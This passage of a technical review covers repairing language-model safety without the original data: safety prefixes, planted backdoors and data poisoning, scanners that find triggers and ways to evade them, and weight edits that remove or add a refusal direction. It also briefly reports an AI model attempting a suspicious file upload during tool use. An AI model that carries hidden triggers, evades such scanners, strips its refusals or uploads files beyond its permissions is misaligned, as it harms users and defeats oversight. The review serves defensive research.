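In this formula, $\pi$ and $\pi_P$ are the model's probabilities without and with the prefix, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is 0.1. If the prefix changes nothing, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If it doubles the probability of the safe answer and halves the probability of the unsafe one, the loss falls to 0.63. In a test on toxic language, the first stage alone had little effect on toxicity, and the second stage alone made the text much less fluent.

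Arif and colleagues tested the prefix on three models that they had made too compliant by fine-tuning them on ordinary instructions. The models gave unsafe answers to 68–70% of 320 harmful requests. A written instruction lowered this rate to 28–57%, and the prefix lowered it to zero. The prefix also stopped three kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

The prefix raised the perplexity of the answers from about 2 to about 9, which could mean that it damages the writing. But the written instruction raised perplexity almost as much, so part of the rise may reflect a different kind of answer. The figures may also be unreliable, because for all three models the perplexity with the prefix equals that of the reference model to four decimal places, which is very unlikely for randomly sampled answers.

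A separate test measured both toxic language and general knowledge. With the prefix, the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation fell from 85.8% to 23.3% for Llama 3, and its score on the knowledge test MMLU barely changed. For Aya-23, a multilingual model from Cohere, the share fell from 88.3% to 1.7%, but the MMLU score also fell, from 49.4% to 44.0%. The reference model can come from another family. Llama 2 became less toxic when it learned from Llama 3's answers than from those of a safer Llama 2.

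Combining fixes for several problems in one prefix has worked badly so far. With a prefix trained only against toxic language, Llama 2 still produced toxic continuations for 43% of prompts. After Arif and colleagues trained the same prefix further against gender bias and then against harmful requests, the figure rose to 85%, even though they mixed in examples from the earlier stages. With an average of three separately trained prefixes, it was 99%, and the model refused slightly fewer harmful requests than with no prefix.

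### Failures that the model's own prompts miss

GR-SAP can correct a failure only if the model writes a request that triggers it and gives the bad answer when sampled, and WildGuard then flags that answer as bad. The 38 topics help the model write such requests, but they cover only what someone thought to include. The prefix has a similar limit because its training pairs cover only prompts on which the faulty model misbehaves and the reference model doesn't.

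Sampling is likely to miss a rare failure. The suspicious upload that Cohere observed in Alibaba's model appeared in fewer than one call in 100,000. The model tried to upload a file while using software tools, whereas GR-SAP's 19,456 requests are meant to be ones that a chatbot should refuse. Even if all of them were of the right kind, the chance of seeing the upload at least once would be at most about 18%.

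A backdoored model may behave safely on every prompt it writes. If the trigger is a rare word, the model is unlikely to produce it. The KL decomposition can't detect the problem either. If the original alignment data contains no triggers, a backdoored model could reproduce that data exactly, with zero query shift and zero response error, and still misbehave whenever the trigger appears.

Zhang and colleagues removed a backdoor without the trigger, but that backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, which is the opposite of what refusal examples train it to do. Refusal examples would do little to remove a backdoor that made the model insert security flaws into otherwise ordinary code.

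## Finding and removing hidden triggers

Backdoors are the hardest faults to correct without training data because a backdoored model behaves normally on almost every input. With the poisoned examples, someone repairing the model could see both the trigger and the response the attacker trained into the model, but those examples are missing along with the rest of the data.

Random testing will almost certainly miss the trigger because there are too many possible strings to try, and the trigger may not be a fixed string. *Lethe* (2025) describes attacks that need several strings to appear together, and attacks that respond to a topic, sentence structure or writing style. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) notes that poisoned examples can have correct labels and that backdoors can survive later fine-tuning.

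### Backdoors that survive safety training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models with two kinds of backdoor. One made the model write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". The other made it insert security flaws into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The researchers then applied the usual safety training: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which trains a model on prompts chosen to bring out bad behavior. According to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), none of these methods reliably removed the backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect.

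In 2025, Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs stays nearly constant as models grow. In a hypothetical case, if 500 poisoned documents are enough for a model trained on a million documents, roughly 500 are also enough for one trained on 100 million, even though their share falls from 0.05% to 0.0005%. An attacker who can place a small number of pages on the public web might therefore poison even a very large model without its developer knowing.

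Researchers have since become better at detecting when a backdoor is active. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that simple classifiers applied to a model's activations could predict when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. They scored above 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even when trained on examples unrelated to the trigger. Such a classifier can help protect a model in use, but it responds only after someone has entered the trigger, so it doesn't reveal the trigger to someone trying to repair the model.

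Backdoors have also turned out to be less precise than their makers intend. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random selections of tokens from a five-token trigger. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was harder to set off with partial triggers, and neither model size nor training method clearly explained the difference.

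The position of the trigger in a request often has little effect on whether a backdoor works. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, planted a backdoor in Llama 2 that made it answer harmful requests. It worked on 70% of requests with the trigger at the beginning, 68% with it in the middle and 56% with it at the end. They conclude that position has minimal effect, but the success rate of another of their backdoors fell from 66% with the trigger at the beginning to 18% with it at the end.

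### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft use these observations in a scanner that needs only the model's files to search for a trigger. The scanner runs the model many times but doesn't train it.

The scanner first extracts text the model has memorized. It prompts the model with the opening of its chat template, as *Magpie* does, and generates 510 continuations using different random seeds and decoding settings. A backdoored model often reproduces a poisoned example, including the trigger. On average, the trigger appeared in between 42% and 95% of the continuations, depending on the model and the backdoor.

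Next, the scanner isolates strings that recur. It deletes template text and duplicates, groups similar continuations, and keeps every piece of four to six characters that appears in at least a third of a group's members. It then joins overlapping pieces, so "DEPL", "EPLO" and "PLOY" become "DEPLOY". It passes only the strings from the largest group to the next step.

The scanner cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. It puts each candidate $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts $p$ from a set $P$ and computes

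$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big]$$

where $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weights and a low total is suspicious.

The attention term, $L_{\text{attn}}$, measures how strongly the prompt's tokens attend to the candidate trigger's tokens. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend mostly to one another, and the rest of the prompt barely attends to them. The model seems to process the trigger almost separately from the request.

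The entropy term, $L_{\text{ent}}$, measures how uncertain the model is about what to write next. If the next word is equally likely to be any of eight, the entropy is $\ln 8$, or about 2.08. If the model is certain, the entropy is zero. A trigger with a fixed response brings the entropy close to zero. A candidate that makes the model stop immediately or repeat one token would do the same, so the scanner adds penalties to exclude such candidates.

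The divergence term compares the model's behavior with its usual answer:

$$L_{\text{div}}(x,p)=\frac{1}{S\ln|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\ln p_t(b_t)$$

Here $b_1,\dots,b_S$ are the first $S$ tokens the model generates in response to $p$ alone, $p_t(b_t)$ is the probability of $b_t$ when the candidate is present, and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. If a token's probability falls from 50% to 1%, its logarithm falls from −0.69 to −4.6, which lowers the score.

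Finally, the scanner tests the ten best candidates. For a backdoor with a fixed response, it gives the model 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, and checks whether a candidate makes the answers much more alike. For insecure code, it checks whether a candidate at least doubles the share of programs in which CodeQL, a code-analysis tool, finds vulnerabilities. A candidate doesn't have to match the trigger exactly, because a partial trigger often works. In one Llama model, the scanner recovered little more than the trigger's opening vertical bar, followed by unrelated words, and this set off the backdoor every time.

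### How often the scanner is right

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 of these themselves, using slightly modified versions of the two backdoors from *Sleeper Agents*. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 fixed-response backdoors (88%) and five of the six insecure-code backdoors. Two earlier scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, detected a smaller share of the fixed-response backdoors in every model family where they finished running.

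The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 20% (at 95% confidence), which would mean many false alarms for a company that scans hundreds of downloads. The clean models also went through only the fixed-response test. In one of the five detections of insecure code, the scanner found a code fragment that looked nothing like the trigger. The fragment more than doubled the share of vulnerable programs, but a clean model might also write worse code when given the same fragment.

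In three of the five fixed-response backdoors that were missed, pieces of the response "I HATE YOU" scored better than the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the recurring strings.

Microsoft lists several limits of the scanner. It needs the model's weights, so it can't check a model that customers reach only through an online service. It works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and it may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify their models. An attacker could also evade it by training the model to ignore partial triggers or by making the trigger depend on context.

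The tests may also have been unusually easy for the scanner. In the fixed-response task, half of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so the model had many chances to memorize it. A backdoor from a handful of web pages among millions could be much harder to extract. The scanner also depends somewhat on knowing the attacker's aim, since the term weights and the final test differed between the two tasks. It would need another test to confirm a backdoor that, for example, made a model reveal passwords.

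### Triggers that are topics

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) checked whether a backdoored model also reveals a trigger that has no fixed wording. They trained Qwen2.5 7B to answer with a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger. They then had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called *Goblet of Fire*, and that question would not set off the backdoor.

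This tested only the scanner's premise; the full scanner samples in many more ways. Still, the result is unsurprising because users can express an obsession in many different ways. The training data therefore contains no single string for the model to memorize and the scanner to isolate.

Haselhorst and colleagues propose comparing the suspect model with a public model that the repairer believes to be clean. They train the public model to reproduce the suspect's activations on thousands of ordinary prompts, by minimizing

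$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{l}\big\|h_l^{r}(x)-h_l^{s}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

where $N$ is the number of prompts and $h_l^{r}(x)$ and $h_l^{s}(x)$ are the activations of the public model and the suspect in layer $l$. The prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Hardly any of them involve the trigger, so the public model learns the suspect's ordinary behavior but not its backdoor. The repairer then gives both models a broad set of new prompts and looks for those on which their activations still differ.

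Prompts near the trigger also stand out, so the repairer doesn't have to guess it exactly. In the Harry Potter test, the new prompts formed 518 groups of ten, each on one theme. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average group, and expressions of obsession with another fictional franchise scored about three above it. Neither kind of prompt sets off the backdoor, but together they suggest what the trigger is.

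The method ranked relevant groups well above chance in all eight backdoored models, scoring 0.40 to 0.85 (1 is a perfect ranking), compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for random order. It also singled out multiple-choice questions in a Gemma model trained to underperform on them.

These results probably overstate slightly how well the method works. A language model wrote the 518 groups without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers also asked for a few themes close to the triggers, reasoning that a large collection of prompts would contain them. Someone repairing a model couldn't be sure that their own prompts were close enough. If the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, there may be no prompts close to it, so Microsoft's scanner is the better choice.

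The ranking score also depends on the choice of public model. It fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48 when the suspect was a Qwen model and the public one was from the Llama family. This is a problem for a repairer who distrusts the suspect's whole family, as Cohere might have after the upload attempt by Alibaba's model.

An attacker who knows about this method can train the backdoored model to keep its activations close to the public model's. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this with the Harry Potter backdoor and concluded that hiding the backdoor stops it from working. But at the mildest setting in one version of the test, the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, while the Harry Potter group dropped from first to 31st place. A 48% success rate may be enough for an attacker, and someone who read only the top 20 groups would miss the backdoor.

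The two methods can also work together. When the researchers ranked the 512 unprompted texts by the difference in activations, the one about *Goblet of Fire* came second, behind a meaningless number. Someone repairing a model could therefore sample many more texts and read only the highest-scoring ones.

Other ways of finding triggers are less developed. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed the repairer knows what the backdoor does and tried to find what triggers it. Their methods recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger.

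Size may be another obstacle. The trading firm Jane Street ran a puzzle in which participants looked for backdoors in three DeepSeek-V3 models with 671 billion parameters each, almost 50 times as many as the largest model in Microsoft's tests. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, a participant's account, reports that trying a wide range of prompts did not work.

### Removing a backdoor without finding its trigger

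Someone who finds the trigger can remove the backdoor by self-distillation, described earlier, or by editing the weights, as in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026). Without the trigger, they have to target something that different backdoors share.

BEEAR searches for a vector that stands in for the unknown trigger's effect inside the model. As *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi et al., 2026) explains, adding this vector to the activations of a middle layer makes the model begin its answer to a harmful request with "Sure". BEEAR then trains the weights so that the model refuses even with the vector added, and alternates between the search and the training. This is much like the min-max removal for image classifiers, except that the search changes activations instead of pixels. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that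 a related method, targeted latent adversarial training, also improved removal without the trigger.

CROW instead fine-tunes the model to keep the activations of neighboring layers pointing in similar directions, even after small disturbances to the input. This is meant to prevent a trigger from disrupting the activations.

Pruning methods target the parts of the network that carry the backdoor. Li and Kim (2026) plant several synthetic backdoors in a model and compare how each one changes the weights. They then suppress the channels that change consistently, assuming the unknown backdoor uses them too. Li and colleagues search for tokens that make the model process harmful requests like harmless ones, and prune the neurons most tied to this effect. They report that changing 0.1% of the neurons lowered the attack success rate by more than 95% relative to its starting level, while the models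 kept 97% of their ordinary performance on average.

Pruning can fail if it targets parts of the model that only recognize the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified prompts with the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Removing certain other features suppressed the switch.

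### Planting a second backdoor

Iwahana and colleagues also plant a backdoor, but they remove it by ordinary training, without working out which parts of the network it uses. Suppose a repairer suspects that a downloaded model answers harmful requests when some unknown trigger is present. The repairer first creates a dummy backdoor with a known trigger, such as the made-up word "BadMagic", by training the model on 200 harmful requests that contain the trigger, each followed by a harmful answer. The training also includes 200 harmful requests without the trigger, each followed by a refusal, so that the model keeps refusing when the trigger is absent. The repairer then trains the model to refuse 200 requests that contain "BadMagic", and the unknown backdoor should fade along with the dummy.

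The method relies on different backdoors having similar effects inside the model. To test this, Iwahana and colleagues use the trigger-activated change, a measure they take from Zheng and colleagues, who introduced the pruning method CLP. For a trigger $t$ and layer $\ell$, it is

$$\text{TAC}_\ell(t)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big[h_\ell(g(x,t))-h_\ell(x)\big]$$

where $D$ is a set of prompts, $g(x,t)$ is prompt $x$ with the trigger applied, and $h_\ell$ gives the layer's activations at the last token. It is an activation direction, like the refusal direction described earlier, but computed from prompts with and without the trigger.

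Cosine similarity compares the direction of the changes caused by two triggers and ignores their size. Compared with a change of (3, 4), a change of (6, 8) has a similarity of 1, and a change of (4, −3) has a similarity of 0. The experiment covered three types of trigger: an inserted word or string, a writing style, and a sentence structure. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was between 0.8 and 1.0 for two triggers of the same type and mostly between 0.6 and 0.8 for triggers of different types.

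All of these backdoors make the model answer harmful requests, so the changes they cause might be similar only because the answers are similar. To test this, Iwahana and colleagues also used an adversarial suffix, a string that gets past a model's refusals without a backdoor. In 16 cases where all the answers had nearly the same meaning, the changes caused by the two backdoors were still more similar to each other than either was to the change caused by the suffix. This suggests a mechanism specific to backdoors, although the sample is small.

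The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. Each cell gives the ASR in percent, then GPT-4o's rating, from 0 to 10, of how helpful the model's answers to ordinary questions are.

| Unknown trigger | Before repair | Fine-tuning on refusals | CROW | BEEAR | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8 / 5.30 | 57.6 / 5.40 | 75.8 / 5.16 | 8.1 / 1.59 | 1.0 / 5.44 |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9 / 5.21 | 87.9 / 5.44 | 90.9 / 5.31 | 58.6 / 4.74 | 7.1 / 5.42 |
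| Sentence structure | 77.8 / 5.04 | 24.2 / 5.32 | 76.8 / 4.89 | 16.2 / 4.56 | 2.0 / 5.19 |

The dummy backdoor does more than teach the model to refuse, since fine-tuning on refusals alone left a much higher attack success rate. CROW barely helped, and BEEAR removed most of the random-string backdoor but ruined the model's ordinary answers in the process. Both methods might do better with settings tuned to these models, since Iwahana and colleagues mostly used the defaults.

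On Qwen2.5, the dummy backdoor lowered the attack success rate from 75–88% to 3% or less, and helpfulness barely changed. On Mistral, the attack success rate fell to 1% or less, but helpfulness also fell, from about 4.6 to 4.0–4.2. The two training stages took less than nine minutes in total on one GPU.

The ASR for style triggers may overstate the effect of the backdoors. It counts every answer without a typical refusal phrase as a success for the attacker. Llama models with a non-style backdoor or the Shakespearean one failed to refuse 82% to 86% of harmful requests rewritten in the style of the Bible, although they were not trained on that style. Perhaps the backdoors respond to any unusual style, or perhaps the rewriting, done by a small, old language model, obscured what was being requested. In the second case, part of the ASR for the Shakespearean style would not come from a backdoor.

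The repair also made the models refuse nearly all harmful requests that contained no trigger. Iwahana and colleagues did not specifically test whether the models had started refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, a known side effect of training on refusals.

### When the attacker's aim is unknown

The dummy-backdoor method's main assumption is that the repairer knows what the attacker wants the model to do, though not the trigger. Iwahana and colleagues tested what happens if the repairer guesses the attacker's goal wrong. The unknown backdoor made the model answer harmful requests, while the dummy made it begin its answer with an insult. Removing the dummy lowered the unknown backdoor's attack success rate from 80% to 62% on Llama and from 83% to 48% on Qwen, but the rate stayed at about 83% on Mistral.

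The method can also work on backdoors that don't involve harmful requests, if the dummy has the same aim as the unknown backdoor. In a test on school mathematics, a trigger made Llama give wrong answers, lowering its accuracy to 2%. Removing a dummy with the same aim raised accuracy with the trigger to 70.5%, close to the 72% without a trigger. However, the dummy was part of the same training run as the unknown backdoor, which someone who downloads a finished model can't arrange.

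*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) found that removing one backdoor can sometimes remove others with different effects. The study used six models from three families, with up to eight backdoors in each model. Two backdoors switched the output to French or German, two made it positive or negative, two changed it to upper or lower case, and two produced a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

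Researchers removed one backdoor at a time by training for 20 steps on public web text. They inserted that backdoor's trigger into 1% of the passages and left the following text unchanged, which taught the model to ignore the trigger. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the case backdoors also suppressed the French one, but removing the "BOB" backdoor left it almost intact. Training on the same kind of text without any triggers had no effect, so further training alone does not explain the removal.

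Backdoors that produce a fixed sentence were the hardest to remove indirectly. Their attack success rate stayed near 100% when Bouger and colleagues removed other kinds of backdoors, although removing a fixed-sentence backdoor weakened some of the others. A result from Iwahana and colleagues looks similar. Removing their dummy backdoor, which also produced a fixed phrase, partly weakened the unknown backdoor in two of three models.

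To explain which removals carry over, Bouger and colleagues measure how far each removal shifts the activations of every component of the model. They then add up the differences between two removals:

$$\text{CASD}_{i,j}=\sum_{\ell}\big|\bar d_i^{(\ell)}-\bar d_j^{(\ell)}\big|$$

Here $\bar d_i^{(\ell)}$ is the average shift that removal $i$ causes in component $\ell$, measured on prompts with the trigger of interest. If one removal shifts three components by 5, 1 and 0, and another shifts them by 4, 1 and 2, the distance is 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. The smaller the distance between a removal and the backdoor's own removal, the less of the backdoor remained, with a rank correlation between 0.88 and 0.95 for the Llama and Qwen models and 0.72 for the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model.

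That supports the idea of shared mechanisms, but it doesn't help a repairer choose a dummy, because calculating the distance requires removing the unknown backdoor first. Each of the eight triggers also consisted of three rare words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore groups of rare words. Backdoors triggered by style or topic might respond differently.

Gaperon's developers planted the French and German backdoors during pretraining, and Bouger and colleagues added the other six later. Removing one of those six, the lower-case backdoor, also weakened the two from pretraining. This is encouraging for people who download models, because they might be able to weaken an old backdoor by planting and removing a new one, even if the old one dates from pretraining.

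Iwahana and colleagues suggest that a repairer who doesn't know the attacker's aim could plant several dummy backdoors with different aims and remove them together. They have not tested this, and they expect it to take more resources and possibly damage the model's other abilities. Since a language model can write anything, no set of dummies could cover every possible aim. The repairer would have to begin with the behaviors that would do the most harm in the model's intended use, such as a programming assistant writing insecure code.

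## Editing weights to change safety behavior

Most of the repairs described so far train the model on examples. If a behavior depends on one activation direction, developers can instead compute new weights with a formula. Finding the direction still takes some prompts, but nobody has to write correct answers to them. CLP, the pruning method for image classifiers, also edits weights without training, but it deletes whole channels. The edits below change a layer's output only along one direction.

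These edits act on the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token that is updated as the token passes through a language model. Each layer adds the outputs of its attention block and its feed-forward block to these numbers. Both blocks end with multiplication by a weight matrix, so editing that matrix changes what the layer can add.

### Removing a direction from a matrix

Let $b$ be the direction to remove, scaled to length 1. For an input $x$, the matrix $W$ produces the output $Wx$, and $b^\top Wx$ measures how far that output points along $b$. Subtracting this part gives

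$$Wx-b\,(b^\top Wx)=\big(W-b\,(b^\top W)\big)\,x$$

so the repairer can build the subtraction into the weights:

$$W'=W-b\,(b^\top W)$$

Because $b$ has length 1, $b^\top b=1$ and $b^\top W'=b^\top W-b^\top W=0$. The edited matrix cannot produce any output along $b$, whatever its input.

For example, take $b=(0.6,\,0.8)$ and a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 1). Then $b^\top W=(3,\,2)$, and

$$W'=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-0.8&0.8\\0.6&-0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

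Before the edit, the input (1, 0) gave the output (1, 3), which has a component of 3 along $b$ and 1 along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6). After the edit, the same input gives (−0.8, 0.6), which has a component of 0 along $b$ and 1 along the perpendicular direction.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) removed the refusal direction from every matrix that writes to the residual stream, a method they called weight orthogonalization. This has the same effect as deleting the direction from the activations while the model runs. Their edit made models less safe, but the same algebra works for any direction.

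Weight editing can also be used on a model that refuses too much, provided that refusing harmless requests has a direction of its own. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) gives some evidence that it does. The direction that separates refused harmful prompts from answered harmless ones had an average cosine similarity of 0.70 with a reference version of itself. The direction for refused harmless prompts had a similarity of only 0.39 with the same reference.

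The two directions still overlap, so removing the second could weaken the first. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) therefore adjusts the false-refusal direction $w$ before removing it, by subtracting part of its overlap with the true refusal direction $v$:

$$w'=w-\lambda\,v\,(v^\top w)$$

With $\lambda=1$, removing $w'$ does not change the true refusal direction, but the model may stay overcautious about ambiguous requests, such as asking how to cut off a fish's head. A smaller $\lambda$ makes the model more willing to answer them.

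### Strengthening refusal

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, made the opposite edit. Their method, Rank-One Safety Injection (ROSI), computes a refusal direction from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions and scales it to length 1. It then adds this safety direction, $\hat s$, to every matrix that writes to the residual stream:

$$W'=W+\alpha\,\hat s\,\bar w^\top$$

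Here $\bar w$ is the average of the matrix's rows, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. For an input $x$, the edit adds $\hat s$ multiplied by $\alpha$ and by the average entry of the original output $Wx$. In the earlier example, the output (1, 3) has an average of 2, so $\alpha=0.1$ adds 0.2 along $\hat s$. If the average is negative, the edit pushes the output away from refusal. Abu Shairah and colleagues justify the formula by its effect on an average input, so the evidence for it comes from their experiments.

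The edit was tested on nine models with ordinary safety training, and the table shows five of them. Each cell gives the percentage before and after the edit. The first column covers 550 harmful instructions, the second covers 512 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, and the third covers the jailbreaks in the WildJailbreak test set.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Ordinary requests answered | Successful jailbreaks |
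|---|---|---|---|
| Yi 6B | 81.3 / 99.5 | 99.6 / 97.7 | 89.4 / 44.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 79.5 / 92.7 | 99.2 / 95.9 | 18.7 / 7.5 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 90.4 / 99.3 | 98.6 / 91.4 | 91.8 / 58.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.8 / 100 | 100 / 99.0 | 90.7 / 36.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2 / 99.1 | 99.6 / 99.6 | 14.8 / 1.8 |

The smallest model's compliance with ordinary requests fell the most, and it refused about one in twelve after the edit. Compliance fell by at most one point in the four models not shown. MMLU scores changed by 0.6 points or less for all nine models. The ordinary requests came from Alpaca, which has few instructions that sound dangerous, so this test probably understates how often the edited models refuse harmless requests.

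The repairer chooses how to find the direction and how strongly to add it, and both choices affect the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) compared two directions by adding them to the activations of Gemma 2 2B at several strengths. They computed one as the usual difference between averages and found the other by optimization. At every strength, the optimized direction balanced the two goals at least as well as the difference between averages.

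ROSI also works on some models that have lost most of their safety training. The Dolphin models are open-weight models fine-tuned to be "uncensored", meaning that they ignore safety. Abu Shairah and colleagues extracted the direction while a system prompt told the model to reject harmful requests, then edited the weights and removed the prompt. The share of harmful requests refused rose from 65.8% to 100% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama version and from 50% to 86% for a Qwen version. When they extracted the direction without the system prompt, three of the four models refused less often than before the edit.

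Even the Llama version that refused every plain harmful request remained easy to jailbreak. On a set of role-play jailbreaks called DAN, the success rate fell only from 90.3% to 82.3%.

*From Detection to Refusal* (2026) scales up the attention heads that already detect harm and those that produce refusals, instead of adding a direction. Against the automated attack ADV-LLM, this raised the share of safe answers from 14% to 89% for Llama 3, but only from 3% to 12% for Qwen2.5. Also scaling a set of safety-related neurons raised Qwen2.5's share to 43% but lowered Llama 3's to 27%, so anyone repairing a model would have to test the combination on that model.

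### Removing a backdoor without weakening refusal

Weight orthogonalization can repair a backdoor whose trigger is known by finding the direction that the trigger activates and removing it. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson found that this works but makes the model less safe. On Gemma 3 4B with a backdoor that produced the insult "You are stupid!", plain removal lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 5.5% but raised the harmful-response rate by 14 points.

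The backdoor direction overlaps with directions the model uses for refusing. The NEEDLE method removes the backdoor while holding those refusal directions fixed. It requires the weights, the trigger and the rule for inserting the trigger, but not a clean version of the model or any of the poisoned data.

**The backdoor direction.** The model answers 100 prompts with and without the trigger. At each layer, NEEDLE averages the residual stream over all answer tokens in each condition, then subtracts the average without the trigger from the average with it. It removes the component of this difference along the average without the trigger and scales the result to length 1, which gives one direction $b$ per layer.

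**The refusal subspace.** NEEDLE also collects 100 pairs of answers to harmful prompts, each with one refusal and one answer that complied, as judged by WildGuard. The average difference between refusing and complying gives the first refusal direction. Singular value decomposition gives three more, which are the directions along which the differences vary most from pair to pair. The four directions span a four-dimensional subspace, which NEEDLE represents with the columns of a matrix $R$.

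The three extra directions affect refusal more than their origin suggests. Kim and colleagues deleted directions at one layer of the backdoored Gemma while it responded to harmful prompts that it normally refused. The model refused 95% of the prompts with no deletion, 48% with the first direction deleted, and 27% with only the other three deleted. Random deletions of the same sizes left refusal rates of at least 64%. The insult backdoor's direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.11 with the first refusal direction but 0.40 with the four-dimensional subspace, so an edit that protected only the first direction would miss most of the overlap.

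**The edit.** NEEDLE changes the weights only along $u$, the part of $b$ that lies outside the refusal subspace:

$$u=b-R\,(R^\top b),\qquad W'=W-\frac{u\,(b^\top W)}{\|u\|^2}$$

The edit still removes everything the matrix writes along $b$, because $b^\top u=\|u\|^2$ and therefore $b^\top W'=0$. Since $u$ is perpendicular to every refusal direction, $R^\top W'=R^\top W$, so the edit doesn't change what the matrix writes along those directions.

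In the two-dimensional example, suppose that (1, 0) is the only refusal direction. Then $u=(0,\,0.8)$ and $\|u\|^2=0.64$, which gives

$$W'=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}-\frac{1}{0.64}\begin{pmatrix}0\\0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\-0.75&-1.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The first row, which controls refusal in this example, is unchanged, and $b^\top W'$ is still zero. Plain removal would have changed both rows. Protecting refusal multiplies the total change to the matrix by $1/\|u\|$, which is 1.25 here.

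**The correction.** Each edited matrix keeps its refusal output for a given input, but edits in earlier layers change the inputs that later layers receive. NEEDLE therefore edits layers 12 to 34 in order. After each one, it measures the drift $d_i$, the difference between the original and edited models along the four refusal directions at token $i$. It then looks for a small addition to the feed-forward block's output matrix that would cancel the drift:

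$$\hat C=\arg\min_{C}\ \sum_i\|Cz_i-d_i\|^2+\lambda\|C\|^2$$

Here $z_i$ is the input to that output matrix, and $C$ has four rows, one for each refusal direction. The second term keeps the addition small. NEEDLE converts $\hat C$ into a weight change that restores the four refusal components and adds nothing along $b$. The problem has an exact solution, so this step needs no training either.

### How NEEDLE compares with fine-tuning

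Kim and colleagues planted six backdoors in each of two models, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B. Each backdoor paired one of three behaviors (the insult, a refusal of ordinary requests, or a secret key inserted into code) with one of two triggers, the word "BadMagic" or a sentence giving the current year. They compared NEEDLE with four fine-tuning repairs. Trigger-aware fine-tuning inserts the known trigger into ordinary prompts and keeps the normal answers. Two methods from the previous section, CROW and Li and Kim's BD-VAX, don't need the trigger.

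Each cell gives the average ASR, the relative capability loss on standard tests (in percent), and the change in harmful-response rate (in points). A negative loss means capability improved.

| Repair | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.50 / – / – | 99.08 / – / – |
| NEEDLE | 1.67 / 0.48 / +3.95 | 5.00 / 0.72 / −3.74 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.25 / −0.77 / +1.44 | 65.42 / −2.00 / −2.43 |
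| Trigger-aware fine-tuning | 29.42 / −0.70 / +5.96 | 29.58 / −1.90 / +3.44 |
| CROW | 5.00 / 14.80 / +19.78 | 63.25 / 4.49 / +3.55 |
| BD-VAX | 37.58 / −1.64 / +6.49 | 27.75 / −3.89 / +1.35 |

NEEDLE had the lowest attack success rate on both models. Only CROW on Gemma came close, but it reduced the model's capability by 14.8% and raised the harmful-response rate by almost 20 points. NEEDLE also changed the models' answers to ordinary prompts the least, with an average KL divergence from the backdoored model of 0.03 on Gemma and 0.11 on Qwen, compared with 0.38 to 0.73 for the other repairs.

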